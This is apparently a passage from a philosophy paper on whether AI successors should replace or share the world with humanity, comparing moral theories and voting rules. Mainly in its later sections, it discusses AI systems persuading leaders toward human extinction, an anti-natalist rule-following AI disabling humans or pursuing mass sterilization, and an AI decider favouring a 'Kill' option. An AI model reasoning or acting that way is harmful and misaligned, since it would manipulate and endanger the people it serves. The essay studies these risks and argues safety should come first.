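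Others think that the end of humanity would be terrible even if everyone chose it. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) replies to Finneron-Burns from a position closer to hers than Sidgwick's, arguing that merely possible people may have a claim to exist. Universal childlessness could then be wrong regardless of its effect on total welfare. But this argument could also support replacing humanity, because if possible humans have claims to exist, possible successors presumably do too, and there could be far more of them.

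Without such claims, the rights theory gives no reason against a voluntary end to humanity. Suppose we replace Displace in the worked case with a Fade out option that has the same scores on the other two theories. Even under the wider ban, the rights theory ranks Fade out equal first, and the Borda rule chooses it whenever *p* is between one third and 0.6. This is much less alarming than the same result for Displace, provided the people involved really consent. But a government can bring this outcome about only by encouraging people to have fewer children, and the encouragement may affect how free their choice is.

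D'Alessandro worries about a persuasive AI that wants humanity to end. It would only have to convince a fairly small group of leaders who could persuade or coerce the rest. It might do so without lying, by knowing its audience extremely well. There is no sharp line between skilled persuasion and manipulation, so an AI with strict rules against deceiving people might still consider the campaign permissible. D'Alessandro compares the result to a suicide under the influence of mental illness or social pressure, which can be a tragedy even if the person chose it. This seems right, and it applies to economic pressure too. If people remain childless because successors have bought the land, their choice is weak evidence that they wanted humanity to end.

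### Successors as insurance

The mildest proposal would create successors only if humanity were about to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve the species. But if runaway climate change or an incurable virus made that impossible, they think humanity should pass on what it can to humanoid robots that copy the knowledge, character and memories of particular people, or of humans in general.

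These robots would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would still preserve part of what is valuable about us, because they could behave well, keep learning about the world, and perhaps restart sentient life from simple chemicals. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting a machine-learning algorithm choose which human traits to copy, since people would disagree about the choice and might have little time to settle it. Voters could decide whether to rely on the algorithm.

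Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes preparing AI successors in case humanity goes extinct as an insurance policy, but doubts its value. The effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. The policy is also least reliable if AI causes the extinction. A system that destroyed humanity might well take over the computers on which the successors would run, and if friendly AI were strong enough to protect the successors, it could presumably have protected the humans. Still, Erler accepts that it would be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case.

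The second doubt is about consciousness. Few people would want extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, even if they wrote great novels or mastered the piano. For the same reason, a world of unconscious machines that kept making discoveries, with nobody to appreciate them, would seem to have little value. Erler thinks the proposal is much stronger if the successors are conscious. If they also inherited enough of our minds for each person to survive as one of them, the extinction of our species would be "benign".

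A backup seems to violate no one's rights, as long as its builders don't take the resources by force. A special obligation to humanity might even support it, since people who value their culture usually want something of it to survive. But the impartial theory gives it a low score. In the worked case, the "Humans only" option scores 10. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will die out for other reasons, and conscious successors would then achieve the full 100, the backup adds at most 10 points, for a total of 20. The "Share" option scores 90, so an impartialist would still want to create the successors now.

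A backup would also change how an impartialist views disasters. Without successors, the impartial theory gives people a strong reason to save humanity. Once good successors are ready to take over, the theory implies that human extinction would raise the value of the future from 10 to 100. An official who accepted it might see no reason to hurry with a vaccine. A ban on killing doesn't clearly forbid this delay, because letting people die is not the same as killing them. The objection again comes from the special-obligation theory, along with any duty of rescue in the rights theory. Anyone who builds such a backup would therefore need a separate guarantee that the people in charge will still try to save humanity.

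### What the successors could claim

It is hard to see why the rights theory in the worked case should protect only humans. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out that many deontologists and contract theorists accept something like the principle that beings whose capacity for conscious practical deliberation is at least as good as ours deserve at least equal rights. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also consider it a reasonable scientific prediction that AI systems will soon have that capacity.

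They describe a similar threat to human priority from utilitarian premises. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If many of them can feel even a millionth as much pleasure and pain as a human, and if concern should be proportional to that capacity, insects together matter as much as ten trillion people, over a thousand times the human population. An impartialist who wants to replace humans with AI should therefore check whether the argument favors AI or much smaller creatures, such as insects.

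A deontologist might answer that rationality and emotional depth put humans above insects. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong respond that future machines could surpass us in both respects, and that we might then have a duty to create them and "bow out". They find it suspiciously convenient to suppose that only humans have met the one threshold that matters. They claim only that if common views about moral standing are right, human priority is in serious danger, and they don't endorse the radical conclusion itself. One of them is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve their usual priority, while the other would rather revise any principle that implies this.

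They don't refute a middle position, which is that rights might depend on reaching a certain level of deliberation, with everyone above that level having the same rights. Successors would then be our equals however clever they became, and it would be wrong to kill either group for the other's sake. Before anyone builds successors, choosing the Humans only option violates no rights. Afterward, a government could return to that option only by destroying them, which would be murder under the same theory, and taking back their share of the world would be dispossession.

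Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that AIs with no morally relevant differences from humans would deserve similar consideration, and that we would probably have additional obligations to them because we created them. People who have a special obligation to humanity could therefore also have one to its AI successors, and the two could conflict.

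The Share option might also wrong the successors. It depends on the successors respecting human rights, and their makers might try to ensure this through testing and training that would be cruel if done to a person. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, an emulation of a human brain whom a fictional company, OpenMind, harms while aligning her. The paper rejects the defense that OpenMind hasn't wronged Emma because her life is good on balance and the realistic alternative was not to create her. One of its replies is that even if enough pleasure could make up for such wrongs, market pressures make it very unlikely that companies would compensate AI systems this way.

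If these objections to Share hold under the rights theory, Humans only becomes its single top-ranked option. If Share ranks second, because training successors harshly is less bad than killing or dispossessing humanity, the theory's ranking matches the special-obligation theory's and reverses the impartial theory's. When *p* is below one half, the Borda rule then chooses Humans only, and when *p* is above one half, it chooses Kill. Share can win only if its builders find a way to protect humans without mistreating the successors.

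It is also uncertain which machines would have these rights. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes a debate mostly about sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, though some contributors accept that robust agency might be enough even without consciousness. The paper also mentions a proposal to build only AI systems that are clearly conscious, if that is possible, or clearly not conscious. A government that followed this proposal would at least know whether it was about to create new holders of rights.

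### When the decision-maker is an AI

So far a human has been making the choice, but governments may eventually leave such decisions to AI systems. An AI could share all of a human official's moral credences and still have reason to choose differently, because the special-obligation theory is agent-relative.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that objective moral laws, if they exist, bind every rational agent, whether biological or digital. On this view, a ban on killing people binds a machine as well as us. But the rule that humans owe humanity more than they owe other beings applies only to humans. Bernard Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who know that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He thought humans would be right to resist them, out of something like loyalty to humanity. D'Alessandro gives this view some credence and applies it to an AI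 that we believed to be impartially good. However, the aliens don't have this loyalty, and the AI need not have it either.

If the special-obligation theory gives an AI no special reason to favor humans, the AI's remaining reasons are presumably impartial, so the theory ranks the options just as the impartial theory does. The ranking is the same if the theory requires every agent to favor its own kind. In the worked case, under the Borda rule with the wider ban, Kill then wins whenever *p* is above one ninth, compared with about 0.53 when a human decides. If the ban covers only killing, Displace wins for *p* up to one third and Kill wins above that.

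The result under MEC changes as well. If the AI uses the impartial scores for both theories, Kill beats Share by 10 points on each, and only the rights theory favors Share. At a *p* of 0.4, a human decision-maker would choose Share whatever the penalty for violating rights. An AI with the same credences would choose Share only if the penalty for Kill exceeded about 23.

Humans could try to pass on their obligation to an AI. A nanny owes a child things that a stranger doesn't, because the parents entrusted the child to the nanny and the nanny agreed. An AI that accepted a role as humanity's trustee might have similar duties. But this protects humans only if the AI keeps its promises, so the protection again depends on a general moral rule and on how the AI interprets that rule.

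It might seem safest, then, to give an AI strict rules against harming people. D’Alessandro argues that this would not necessarily make it safe. Most deontologists no longer defend absolute rules. They tend to hold that harms count for much more than benefits of the same size. That sounds cautious, but it can support anti-natalism:

1. Anyone who creates a person causes all the pleasures and pains of that person's life.
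2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The benefits of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So it is wrong to create people.

If harms count ten times as much as benefits, for example, even a life with five times as much pleasure as pain comes out negative, whereas it comes out positive if they count twice as much. D'Alessandro considers lowering the weight, but notes that the closer the weight gets to one, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

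An AI that accepted the argument would not have to attack anyone. If its rules are agent-relative, they forbid it from creating people but don't require it to stop humans from doing so. D'Alessandro describes two ways it could still become dangerous. In the first, the AI expects humans to use it, or a later version of it, to settle the galaxy or mass-produce digital minds. If its aim is to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it could decide to disable about 10¹⁰ humans now to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more beings later.

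The second way is through caring whether others follow the rules too. Someone who thinks it matters that they don't kill innocent people will usually also prefer a world with fewer such killings. An AI with that preference could try to end human reproduction by any means its rules allow. It could use persuasion, and it might consider painless mass sterilization permissible too.

There are good replies to parts of this argument. The first danger depends on treating a constraint as a goal to pursue over one's whole existence. Most defenders of constraints reject this, though D'Alessandro cites several philosophers who defend something close to it. An anti-natalist AI would also be of little help to successionists, because it would want to prevent conscious successors as well as human children. The argument further assumes that the AI accepts one theory and acts on whatever it implies. A human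 who found that their favorite theory recommended extinction would normally take this as evidence against the theory, but D'Alessandro argues that we can't count on a machine to do the same.

Other kinds of deontology can also be dangerous. Some philosophers deny that many deaths are worse than one, and a few of them would settle conflicts with a lottery weighted by the number of people on each side. An AI that used such a lottery to choose between preventing human extinction and preventing the deaths of half the population would have a one-in-three chance of letting humanity die out. D'Alessandro concludes that when morality and safety conflict and the stakes are catastrophic, designers should put safety first, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction.

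Strict rules could also prevent an AI from protecting people. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent". The constitution gives persons an inviolable standing and forbids the agent to violate a moral constraint even to prevent similar or greater violations by others. An AI that followed this constitution would presumably not exterminate humanity, but if it counted lying as a violation, it would also refuse to lie to stop someone else from doing it.
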